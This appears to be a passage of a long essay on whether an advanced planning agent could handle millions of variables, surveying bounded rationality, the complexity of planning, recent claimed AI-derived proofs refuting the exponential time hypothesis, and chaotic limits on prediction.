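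Simon also tried the idea on two middle-game chess positions. He estimated that the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could go about 10^24 ways. Because he looked for a clearly good line instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100. Chess programs now beat people while examining millions of positions, so ignoring as much as Simon did suits a human brain but not a computer. Even those programs examine only a tiny fraction of 10^24.

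For longer plans, Simon suggested scoring each stage on its immediate payoff and on the position it leaves the planner in, such as how much money is left. A company can then plan three years ahead and put a rough value on its position at that point, without working out what it will do in year ten.

### Nearly decomposable systems

A planner can safely leave variables out only if the structure of the world permits it. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains why it often does, using an imagined building whose outside walls let no heat through. Thick walls divide the building into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

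Suppose a building has 1,000 rooms with 100 cubicles each. You would need 100,000 thermometers, one per cubicle, to predict temperatures over the next few minutes. Once the cubicles in each room have reached the same temperature, 1,000 thermometers are enough, and after several days one is enough for the whole building.

Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Its parts form groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. In the short run each group behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends on the others only through totals or averages. A long plan may therefore need fewer variables than a short one. This holds only where details average out, as they do in heat flow, whereas in a chaotic system their effects can grow.

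Simon also proposed the "empty world hypothesis", that most things are only weakly connected with most other things. A million variables form about 500 billion pairs. If each variable depends on ten others, only ten million of those possible connections matter, and a factored MDP can describe them compactly.

It is debatable how much of the world is like this. Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all imaginable systems, but argued that they are common in nature, organisations and the economy. Even his economic example has an exception, since consumer spending affects most industries at once. The blog post *Complex systems* (2011) adds that a business lobby can influence both a government's policy and a healthcare system's strategy without being part of either. A later post, *Simon on complexity* (2013), calls his account "significantly incomplete" by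 the standards of more recent work on complex systems.

Simon himself raised the possibility that the world looks neatly divided because people can't notice or understand the parts of it that aren't. He thought this was not the main explanation, because systems built from stable parts can form much faster than others, so we should expect to find many of them. But if it is partly true, an agent with a larger memory might benefit from considering variables that people ignore only because they can't handle them.

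### Bounded optimality

Satisficing leaves open how high a planner should set its aspirations and whether another method would work better. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian set out a precise standard for judging this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). No real machine can be perfectly rational, taking the best action at every moment, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the right move, but it would take perhaps 10^50 times too long and lose on time.

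Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program instead of the best action:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

Here M is a particular machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is the set of environments it might face. V is the average utility of what happens when the machine runs program l in those environments. The formula needs no separate term for thinking time, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. A program that ignores nearly all variables can therefore achieve higher average utility than one that considers more of them but acts too late.

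A bounded-optimal program always exists, because a finite machine can run only so many programs. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) of them, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, but nobody knows which. Russell and Subramanian find the best program only for much simpler agents, such as a mail-sorting machine that must read each letter's address and choose a bin before the next letter arrives.

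In one example, a letter sorter can use any of three procedures. The first takes two seconds and earns an average reward of 0.2, the second takes five seconds and earns 0.5, and the third takes seven seconds and earns 0.7. If a letter arrives every six seconds, the sorter should use the five-second procedure. On a machine twice as fast, the seven-second procedure takes 3.5 seconds, so the sorter should use that more careful procedure instead, but it must still finish before the next letter arrives.

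They also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if speeding up its machine by some fixed factor would let it do at least as well as any rival on the original machine, however complex the environment becomes. Such a program is "basically along the right lines" and just needs better hardware. Checking every combination of variables fails this test wherever a more efficient method exists, because its disadvantage grows with the size of the problem.

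### The value of computation

An agent also needs to know when to stop thinking. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives a rule that Russell and Eric Wefald developed in 1991. The value of a computation is how much it should improve the agent's decision, minus what the agent loses by thinking longer. If no further computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act.

Suppose a dispatcher knows that its usual route costs $1,000. Another route costs either $800 or $1,300, with equal probability, and a simulation would show which. On average the second route costs $1,050, so without the simulation the dispatcher would take the usual one. With the simulation, it would pay $800 half the time and $1,000 the other half, or $900 on average. The simulation is therefore worth $100. If it costs $30 in computer time and delay, the dispatcher should run it.

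A third route has a 10% chance of costing $750 and otherwise costs more than $1,000. Simulating it costs $30, but would save an average of only $5 if the first simulation found the $800 route, or $25 if it didn't. Either way, the dispatcher should stop simulating, even though a cheaper route may exist.

Real cases are harder because a computation that is useless by itself may make a later one valuable. *Learning to select computations* treats thinking as a Markov decision process, in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations. Finding the best sequence of computations is intractable in general. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes "myopic" methods, which avoid this search by considering only the immediate benefit of each computation and still outperform planners that ignore the value of computation.

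Psychologists apply the same reasoning to people in resource-rational analysis. They ask which ways of thinking would make the best use of a brain's limited time and memory, then check whether people think that way. This would explain why superforecasters can do well without considering vastly more factors than other people. But researchers can excuse almost any mistake by supposing that avoiding it would have taken too much effort, so the analysis is convincing only when they measure that effort independently.

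### A price for each bit

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), put a price on information instead of on time. Their agent starts with a default policy, which is what it would do without further thought, and pays for each bit of information it uses to depart from that default. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. The agent maximises

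Σ P(x) U(x) − λ Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

where x is a plan, U(x) is its utility, Q(x) is the chance that the default policy picks it, P(x) is the chance that the agent picks it after thinking, and λ (lambda) is the price per bit. If information is free, the agent simply maximises expected utility. If it is very expensive, the agent keeps to its default. In between, it chooses each plan with a probability proportional to Q(x) × 2^(U(x)/λ). With a price of $20 per bit and two plans that are equally likely by default, the agent favours the better plan by 2 to 1 if it is worth $20 more, and by 32 to 1 if it is worth $100 more.

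*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) lists other fields that use the same trade-off, including the economics of inattention and some reinforcement learning methods.

The formula also shows why a long list of options need not be a problem. If the default is to pick at random, selecting the single best of 1,024 plans takes ten bits and costs $200, and selecting the best of about a million takes twenty bits and costs $400. But selecting any plan from the best 1% takes 6.6 bits and costs $133, however many plans there are. An agent that tried plans at random would find one after about 100 attempts. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a million policies. A more demanding agent has to search longer, but adding policies doesn't lengthen the search as long as the proportion of good ones stays the same.

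The proportion of possible plans that work often falls as planning problems get larger. If a plan works only when twenty yes-or-no choices are all correct, about one random plan in a million will work, and each further choice that has to be correct halves the proportion. With a million such choices, random search is hopeless. The agent needs either most of the choices to matter little or a way to make them separately.

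Bits are also an imperfect measure of effort. Deciding whether to build a bridge may take only one bit, but the studies behind the decision could take years. Ortega and colleagues assume that a single number can represent all the limits on an agent's thinking, which simplifies the mathematics but hides the fact that some bits take more work than others.

### Subgoals

An agent that can divide a plan into independent parts can make the choices in each part separately. Suppose it has ten possible actions at each of twelve steps. A computer checking a million sequences a second would take nearly twelve days to try all 10^12. If the task splits into four independent blocks of three steps, each block has 1,000 sequences, and the computer can check all 4,000 in four milliseconds. In hierarchical planning, the agent divides the plan by first choosing subgoals and then working out how to reach each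 one.

Simon gives a more extreme case, a safe with ten dials that each have 100 settings. A burglar who tried combinations blindly would need about 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts. Without the clicks, the burglar could not tell that one dial was right until all ten were. Barak and Edelman's long-term goals lack such signs of partial progress. A planner that found reliable ones could turn a long-term goal into a series of short-term goals.

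Subgoals also protect a plan against interruptions. Simon describes two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One has to start a watch again whenever the telephone rings. The other builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and so on, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part, Simon estimates that the first takes about 4,000 times as long as the second to finish a watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, because Simon's shortcut undercounts the second man's work on the units he completes. Plans that take years face plenty of interruptions, so it helps if each stage produces something that will last.

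Hierarchical planning goes wrong if the agent picks the wrong subgoals. Suppose the dispatcher brings every northern parcel to one depot by noon and delivers them from there. If sending half of them straight to customers would be cheaper, the dispatcher will never discover this by improving either stage, because every plan it considers sends all the parcels through the depot.

Planning in separate blocks also goes wrong if the blocks affect each other strongly. A driver who takes a long route in the first block may run out of legal driving hours before the last. The planner can allow for some of these effects. If each block can end in any of 20 conditions that matter to the next, the planner has to search the first block once and each of the three later blocks 20 times. That makes 61 searches of 1,000 sequences each, or 61,000 sequences, which is still easy. But if every sequence of actions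 leaves a different condition that matters later, the planner has to search all 10^12 sequences again.

### The cost of choosing what to ignore

If choosing what to ignore takes as much work as considering everything, ignoring things saves no work. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm show in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that the choice can be hard even in simple settings. In one example, a newspaper company has to plan truck routes in three cities by 5 a.m., and knows exactly how much money each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can do no better than spending three on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third. The extra hour changes the whole allocation, so the company can't find the best allocation by giving each hour to whichever city looks best at the time.

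Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this kind of problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. But the problem becomes easy if each extra hour of thinking always saves less than the one before, and even without that condition there may be methods that work quickly when the numbers involved are small. They note that returns to thinking do tend to diminish, though usually not from the start, because many algorithms need time to set up before they produce anything.

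Deciding how long to think can also lead to a regress, because the decision itself takes time, and the agent could then ask how long to spend on it, and so on. In Ortega and colleagues' theory, the agent avoids this by never calculating the resources its thinking uses. It searches until something interrupts it, then acts on the result it has reached. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) identifies this as the basic difference from Russell's approach. Russell and Subramanian instead avoid the regress by having a designer choose the agent's program once, for use in many decisions.

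Both solutions require work before planning begins. The designer still has to find a good program, and an agent that searches from a default policy does well only if the default is good. Experience can supply both, so ignoring most variables should work best in familiar, repeated problems such as parcel delivery. General knowledge may help an agent that is planning something for the first time and has only one attempt, but the agent has no record of which variables it can safely ignore.

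A more capable agent can search for longer, but how much this helps depends on how rare good plans are. In Ortega and colleagues' simulation, utilities run from 0 to 1 and a random policy averages 0.33. An agent that holds out for one of the best 1% examines about 100 policies and averages 0.99, so searching a thousand times longer would add at most 0.01. But if only one plan in 50,000 were good, 100 attempts would have a 0.2% chance of finding one, and 100,000 attempts would have an 86% chance. The second view of long-range planning fits cases where good plans are easy to find, and the view that a superintelligence would be far ahead fits cases where they are rare.

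More computing power also lets an agent check more variables before ignoring them, but the number of possible interactions grows quickly. Suppose it has to learn from scratch how a million variables affect each other. At a million checks a second, it could test every pair in about six days. But some effects appear only when three variables combine. A strike and a snowstorm, for example, might do no harm unless they coincide while a depot is full. Testing every group of three would take about 5,300 years. A machine ten million times faster could test them in under five hours, but would need about 130 years to test every group of four.

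An agent that already understood parcel networks could skip nearly all of those tests. To measure how much this kind of understanding helps, researchers could hide a few important variables among thousands of unimportant ones in a planning problem, give the same problem to increasingly capable systems, and record which variables each system examined. If the more capable systems found good plans after examining fewer variables, that would support the third view. If they did better only by examining more, speed and memory would matter more than the view's supporters think.

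## Whether computational hardness stops large plans

An agent might know which variables matter and how they affect one another, and still be unable to work out a good plan in time. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh gives this as one reason to doubt that machine intelligence will grow without limit. Some problems require so much more work as they get larger that even exponentially improving computers can't keep up. Others are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every case correctly, however long it runs.

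Theorists have proved that planning includes problems of both kinds. Yet businesses use computers to solve planning problems with millions of variables every day. The theorems are about the hardest cases, so how much they limit planning in practice depends on how often those cases come up.

### From easy problems to impossible ones

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, n. A problem is in the class P if some method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Sorting parcels by postcode, for example, is in P.

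A problem is in NP if a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains this with delivery routes. Suppose a dispatcher asks whether a van can visit every address on a list and return within 100 kilometres. Anyone given such a route can confirm it by adding up the distances. But if the shortest route found so far is 101 kilometres, that doesn't prove that no shorter one exists.

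Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that NP also contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. This open question is called P versus NP. PSPACE contains all of NP and is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. EXPTIME is at least as large as PSPACE and allows a number of steps that grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ.

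A problem is "complete" for one of these classes if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems if they have more time, and it follows that P and EXPTIME are different. At least one of the steps from P to NP to PSPACE to EXPTIME must therefore add harder problems, but nobody has proved which one does.

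### Theorems about planning

Planning is computationally easy if the planner can list every state. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that the time needed to solve a Markov decision process (MDP) grows polynomially with the number of states. But n yes-or-no variables have 2ⁿ states. With 20 variables there are about a million states, which a laptop can handle. With 40, storing one eight-byte value per state takes almost nine terabytes, and with 100 there are about 10³⁰ states.

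A planner with many variables therefore needs a compact description. One of the oldest is STRIPS, which researchers developed for a robot around 1970. It describes the world as a list of facts that are true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. STRIPS assumes that an action always has its stated effects. For example, driving a van from Leeds to York requires the van to be in Leeds, makes "the van is in York" true and makes "the van is in Leeds" false.

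Tom Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

Part of the difficulty is that the shortest plan can be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving 64 discs takes at least 2^64 − 1 moves, or about 585,000 years at a million moves a second. A short rule gives every move, so the plan is easy to find despite its length. Deciding whether a plan exists becomes NP-complete if the plan's length must be at most polynomial in the size of the problem. This restricted problem is often a better model of real planning, since nobody can carry out a plan with 10^19 steps.

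Chance makes planning harder. Michael Littman showed in 1997 that planning for an MDP with a compact description is EXPTIME-complete when the number of steps is unlimited. No method can solve all such problems in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP, because P and EXPTIME are known to differ.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon went further in 1999. They proved that when a planner cannot observe the full state and has no deadline, it is undecidable whether any plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability.

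| Planning problem | Worst case | Unproved assumption behind the claim that it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| MDP with every state listed | Polynomial in the number of states | Not applicable |
| STRIPS, plans of polynomial length | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| STRIPS, plans of any length | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE |
| MDP with a compact description, no step limit | EXPTIME-complete | None |
| Partial observation, no deadline | Undecidable | None |

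Undecidability is probably the least important obstacle in practice, because it arises only when the planner cares about an unlimited future and needs an exact answer. Suppose each step earns at most 1 point and the discount factor is 0.9. Everything after step 88 is then worth less than 0.001 points in total, so the planner can ignore it with almost no loss. The shortened problem may still be very hard, but a computer could in principle solve it.

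### The claims of October and November 2026

Even if P ≠ NP, NP-complete problems might take much less than exponential time. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture that rules this out, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns a problem called 3-SAT, in which a list of rules applies to n on-off switches. Each rule lists three settings, at least one of which must hold, such as "van 3 runs, or van 8 stays in, or depot 2 opens". The task is to find out whether any combination of settings satisfies every rule. Trying them all takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a better algorithm, published in 1985, that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, so each extra switch adds about 62% to the work instead of doubling it. ETH is the claim that this growth factor can never get arbitrarily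 close to 1.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had refuted it. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, OpenAI's algorithm runs in a time of at most

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where m is the number of rules and each O hides a constant factor. The fraction log log n / √log n eventually shrinks towards zero, so the growth factor does approach 1, though extremely slowly. The abstract of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports an algorithm that also breaks the hypothesis and counts how many combinations satisfy the rules. Anthropic credits it to an internal research version of its Claude model.

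Both companies checked their proofs with Lean, software that verifies each logical step. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the one in its paper. Eurasia Review points out that people must still confirm that the formal statement means what its authors intended.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist who had long doubted ETH, are helping to organise an independent examination. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that they asked OpenAI for all its raw data and warned that their participation should not count as certification. Many experts already accept the refutations, though Eurasia Review was still describing them as claims in early December. Fortnow had not verified the proof himself when he wrote that it was safe to assume ETH was false. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simplified versions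 of the proof within days, and Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted another argument against ETH in November.

A month later, the same two companies claimed proofs of a 1979 conjecture that VP and VNP, algebraic relatives of P and NP, are different. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. Both use products that take one number from every row and column. The determinant adds half of these products and subtracts the other half, which allows a shortcut. The permanent adds them all, and the claimed proofs conclude that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute it.

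Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reported that Anthropic's proof had passed three independently written checking programs but that no full review by independent mathematicians had been publicly documented.

Neither result settles P versus NP. The algorithms for 3-SAT take longer than polynomial time, and the algebraic result is about a different task. Eurasia Review illustrates the difference with an algebraic expression that encodes every possible tour of a map. Computing the whole expression may be hard, but a dispatcher who needs one affordable tour doesn't have to compute it.

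Experts' opinions about P versus NP have barely moved. Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH and rose to 96% after the algebraic proofs. He thinks AI might soon prove P ≠ NP, but Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

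### What the new results change for a million variables

These algorithms change almost nothing for large plans. If the hidden constants in OpenAI's formula equal 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, a million switches would take about 2^967,000 steps, compared with 2^1,000,000 for trying every combination. With natural logarithms, the figure would be about 2^706,000. The 1985 algorithm needs about 2^694,000 steps, so it would still be faster at this size. The real constants could make the new algorithm faster or slower than these estimates.

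A far better algorithm that needed only 2^√n steps, a formula Eurasia Review uses as an illustration, would still be too slow to run on a million variables. √n would be 1,000, so the algorithm would need 2^1,000 steps, or about 10^301.

No physical computer could perform that many steps. In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. To reach this limit, it would have to convert all its mass into energy, and it would run at hundreds of millions of degrees. At that rate, it could perform about 10^58 operations in a year. Lloyd later estimated that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang.

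With 10^120 steps, an agent could try every combination of about 400 yes-or-no variables. With an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps for n variables, it could handle about 159,000. Grover's algorithm, which runs on a quantum computer, is the best general method for searching without clues. It needs about the square root of the usual number of steps, so the agent could search every combination of about 800 variables, still far short of a million.

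Walsh is right, then, that better hardware won't let an agent solve the worst cases. But theorems about how the number of steps grows can make a problem seem easier or harder than they prove it to be. A polynomial method that took n^10 steps would need 10^60 for a million variables, which would take Lloyd's computer nearly 60 years. The proof that permanents are hard, on the other hand, gives a surprisingly low minimum at any realistic size. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's bound as 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), where Ω hides another constant. If that constant is 1, the permanent of a million-by-million table takes at least 2 × 10^16 operations, which the fastest supercomputers can perform in a fraction of a second. The true number is probably vastly higher, but nobody has proved it.

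Fortnow points out in his post on P versus NP that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while existing programs work well on the problems people care about. Impagliazzo told AFP that the refutation of ETH would have no immediate consequences for almost anyone (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). Williams was more hopeful and said it opened up the possibility of much more efficient computing in many areas.

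### Large problems that computers already solve

Present-day computers can solve many planning problems with millions of variables. In a linear programme, for example, the goal is to find the cheapest combination of quantities that satisfies a set of constraints, where the costs and constraints are weighted sums of those quantities. An oil company might use one to decide how much of each crude oil to send to each refinery. Linear programming is in P, and commercial software routinely solves problems of this size.

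This works because linear programmes are convex, meaning that any blend of two workable plans is also workable. If no small change would improve a plan, no large change would either. The computer can therefore keep improving a plan without getting stuck at one that is only better than similar plans.

Satisfiability problems like 3-SAT have no such guarantee, but programs called SAT solvers also handle some industrial problems with millions of variables. Chip designers use them to check whether any combination of inputs could make a circuit fail. The solver sets one variable to true or false, works out which other settings this forces, and repeats until it reaches a contradiction. It then finds the settings that caused the contradiction, adds a rule forbidding that combination, and returns to an earlier choice. A rule that forbids one combination of five settings eliminates one in 32 of all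 possible combinations, however many variables there are.

Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm that refuted ETH will never beat this method in practice, even though the algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee.

SAT solvers can also fail on small problems. Suppose 21 parcels must go into 20 lockers that hold one parcel each. They obviously won't all fit. Written as rules about which parcel goes in which locker, the problem has only 420 variables, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the basic kind of reasoning these solvers use needs exponentially many steps as the number of lockers grows. A program that counts the parcels and lockers solves it immediately. The right method matters far more here than the speed of the machine, and a more intelligent agent might be good at finding it.

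Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. According to Eurasia Review, researchers had proved by June that no tour could be more than 69 units shorter, and in May 2004 they finished proving that no tour was shorter at all. The full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor. The problem has about 312 million yes-or-no variables, one for each pair of places that the tour might link directly, and about 10^98,992 possible tours.

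The proof also limits what a more intelligent planner could have achieved. People knew from June 2003 that even a superintelligence could shorten Helsgaun's tour by at most 0.008%. For problems like this one, hardness did not stop people from planning on a large scale, and a superintelligence could plan hardly any better.

Chess is also an example of a problem that is hard in general but where programs do well on the case people care about. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess generalized to boards of any size is EXPTIME-complete, the same level of difficulty as solving MDPs with compact descriptions. Programs still beat people on the standard 64-square board.

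### Good plans without the best plan

A plan close to the best is often good enough, but how much easier it is to find depends on the problem. For 3-SAT, flipping a coin for every switch satisfies seven-eighths of the rules on average, because each rule fails in only one of the eight ways to set its three switches. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee beating that fraction by any fixed margin, even when some combination would satisfy every rule. For tours of cities on a flat map, by contrast, polynomial-time methods can guarantee a tour at most 1% longer than the shortest, or within any other fixed percentage.

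Planning under uncertainty is usually harder to approximate than finding a tour. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* approximates the value of a state as a weighted sum of small pieces, each depending on a few variables. In its example of networked computers, one piece might be the value of having computers 7 and 8 both running. The planner needs only one weight for each piece, instead of a value for every state. If the variables don't interact too densely, it can find the weights without listing the states. The method worked on problems with over 10^40 states.

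Just 133 yes-or-no variables produce 10^40 states. The experiments support the idea that planners can handle the growth in the number of states, but they involved far fewer than a million interacting variables. The method also needs someone to choose suitable pieces, and a bad choice can lead to a bad policy.

Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng developed sparse sampling, a planning method whose running time doesn't depend on the number of states. It needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and produces a possible next state. The planner simulates each action several times from the present state, then does the same from every resulting state, up to its planning horizon. It averages the results and chooses the action with the highest average value. It considers only the states that the simulator produces.

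Suppose a dispatcher has two possible actions at each step and simulates each action ten times. Each step then multiplies the number of simulated futures by 20. Looking five steps ahead takes 3.2 million simulations, and looking ten steps ahead takes about 10^13, or nearly three hours at a billion simulations a second. Looking twenty steps ahead would take over three billion years at the same rate. The number of simulations is the same whether the network has a thousand parcels or a million, although each one takes longer in a larger network.

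Kearns and colleagues also proved that in the worst case, any planner that relies only on such a simulator must do work that grows exponentially with the horizon. In the hardest problems, nothing shows that a choice was right until the whole sequence is right, as with Simon's safe without the clicks. For this kind of planner, looking further ahead increases the work much more than adding variables does.

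### A plan for 12 million goods

The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated the cost of planning a whole economy in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). He took 12 million as the number of distinct goods in the Soviet economy and treated the task as a linear programme, which is about the easiest form it could take. Standard methods take a number of steps proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/h)

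where n is the number of variables, m is the number of constraints and h is the acceptable error. If the constraints grow in line with the variables, the work grows roughly as n^3.5.

Shalizi thought that good commercial software could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes, and generously assumed one second for his calculation. But a plan with only one total for each good doesn't specify where or when to deliver it. A thousand combinations of place and date would raise the number of variables to 12 billion. The work would grow by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, so a computer that solved the smaller problem in one second would take about a thousand years to solve the larger one.

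Faster machines would help far more here than with exhaustive search. A computer ten million times faster could handle 100 times as many variables in the same time, because 100^3.5 is ten million.

Shalizi's formula also doesn't make full use of the fact that most goods have few direct inputs. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who defend central planning, rely on this in their calculations. Suppose each of the 12 million goods needs 100 others. Then only 1.2 billion of the 144 trillion possible links between goods matter. A method that goes through those links a thousand times would perform 1.2 trillion multiplications, which takes seconds on a good workstation. With 12 billion variables and the same number of links for each, it would take a few hours. Such methods don't always reach an accurate answer in a thousand passes, but the estimate shows that computing time depends heavily on the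 assumed structure, and that a thousand years is not a lower limit.

Shalizi raises the more serious difficulty that real economies are not convex. For example, a government must either build a railway or not, because half a railway is of little use. When a plan contains many such choices, linear programming is not enough, and the problem is NP-hard in general. Planners can still look for good approximations, as they do for the travelling salesman problem. They would also need accurate figures for millions of goods, and the knowledge needed to produce those figures is spread among millions of people.

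### Structure in real planning problems

Convexity makes some problems easy. The difficulty of others depends on how their variables connect. Suppose a million yes-or-no choices form a chain, and each affects only its two neighbours. The planner can work along the chain and record the best result so far for each setting of the current choice, which takes about four million comparisons. Now suppose the choices form a square grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and each affects only its four neighbours. A planner that works across the grid in the same way has to record the best result for each of the 2^1,000 (about 10^301) combinations of settings in a column.

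In both cases each variable has few neighbours and the description is short. The grid is harder because no small group of choices separates one half from the other. Simon's nearly decomposable systems are easier to plan for because the links between groups of variables are weak. A planner can often ignore those links at first and correct the errors later.

The difficulty of planning also depends on what actions do. Bylander showed that finding a plan is easy if actions require only that certain facts be true and never make a true fact false, since the agent can then take every useful action without undoing earlier progress. Few real problems are like this, because actions usually make some facts false. For example, when a van drives from Leeds to York, it is no longer in Leeds. But many planning programs first solve a simplified version of the problem that ignores these effects, then use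 the answer to estimate how far they are from the goal.

In 2003, Malte Helmert found that for many of the standard test problems for planning programs, finding a plan is easy but finding the shortest one is NP-hard. For example, a dispatcher with one van and plenty of fuel can always deliver parcels slowly, one at a time, but finding the quickest set of routes is much harder. If fuel is limited, even finding a plan that works can be NP-complete. Hardness is therefore the greatest obstacle when an agent's resources are barely enough to reach its goal, because an agent with money, fuel and time to spare can accept a wasteful plan.

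In *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that computers and algorithms have improved so much that people now seldom meet a problem they can't solve unless they go looking for one. His main exception is codebreaking, because people design codes to be hard to break. An agent whose plan depended on breaking a good code could be stuck however well it planned everything else.

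Experience of this kind is encouraging but biased, because companies give computers the problems they can solve and simplify the rest until the software can handle them. An airline may plan its flights first and its crews afterwards because planning both together would take too long. Such compromises could hide better plans that a more capable agent would find. To measure how much better those plans could be, researchers could calculate a limit on the best possible result for the combined problem, as they did for the Swedish tour. If the existing plan came within 1% of the limit, a superintelligence could improve it very little. A large gap would be harder to interpret, since either the plan or the calculated limit might be far from the best possible result.

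The largest successes also relied on data that were known in advance and didn't change, a simplification unrelated to computational hardness. Helsgaun knew the distance between every pair of places, and those distances stayed the same for the fourteen months it took to prove his tour the shortest. A dispatcher who plans a year of deliveries doesn't know next winter's road closures or next month's orders. The dispatcher can include more possible futures in the calculation, but if the forecasts are wrong, even a perfect solution to the resulting problem can be a bad plan.

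## How far ahead the world can be predicted

Weather forecasters already use models with far more than a million variables. *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, used a European model that covers the globe with over 900 million grid points, and put the limit of useful day-to-day forecasts at around ten days. Faster computers, new satellites and better methods had raised that limit from seven days over the previous thirty years.

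These forecasts fail because small errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is no better than the seasonal average, not because they include too few variables. An agent that plans from predictions needs to know how fast these errors grow, because that determines how much it can gain from better measurements.

### The horizon formula

A system shows sensitive dependence on initial conditions if two nearly identical starting states soon lead to very different results. Chaotic systems do this even though they follow fixed rules with no randomness. The Lyapunov exponent, written here as λ, measures how fast the two states separate. While the gap between them is small, it grows on average as

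error(t) = error(0) × e^(λt)

If λ is positive, errors double every 0.69/λ units of time. To find out how long a forecast stays good enough, set the error at time T equal to the largest error the planner can tolerate, and solve for T:

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error)

If the planner accepts any forecast that beats the long-run average, T is the prediction horizon. A planner with stricter needs has less time.

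Suppose errors double every three days, and a forecast is useful until its error is eight times its initial size. That allows three doublings, or nine days. If instruments become a thousand times more accurate, the initial error shrinks by a factor of about 2^10. It can then double ten more times before it reaches the same size, so the forecast lasts 30 days longer.

Under the formula, tolerating ten times the error extends the prediction horizon by the same amount as measuring ten times more accurately. Keeping spare vans, which lets a planner tolerate more error, may be much cheaper than building better instruments.

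### Twelve bounces of a pinball

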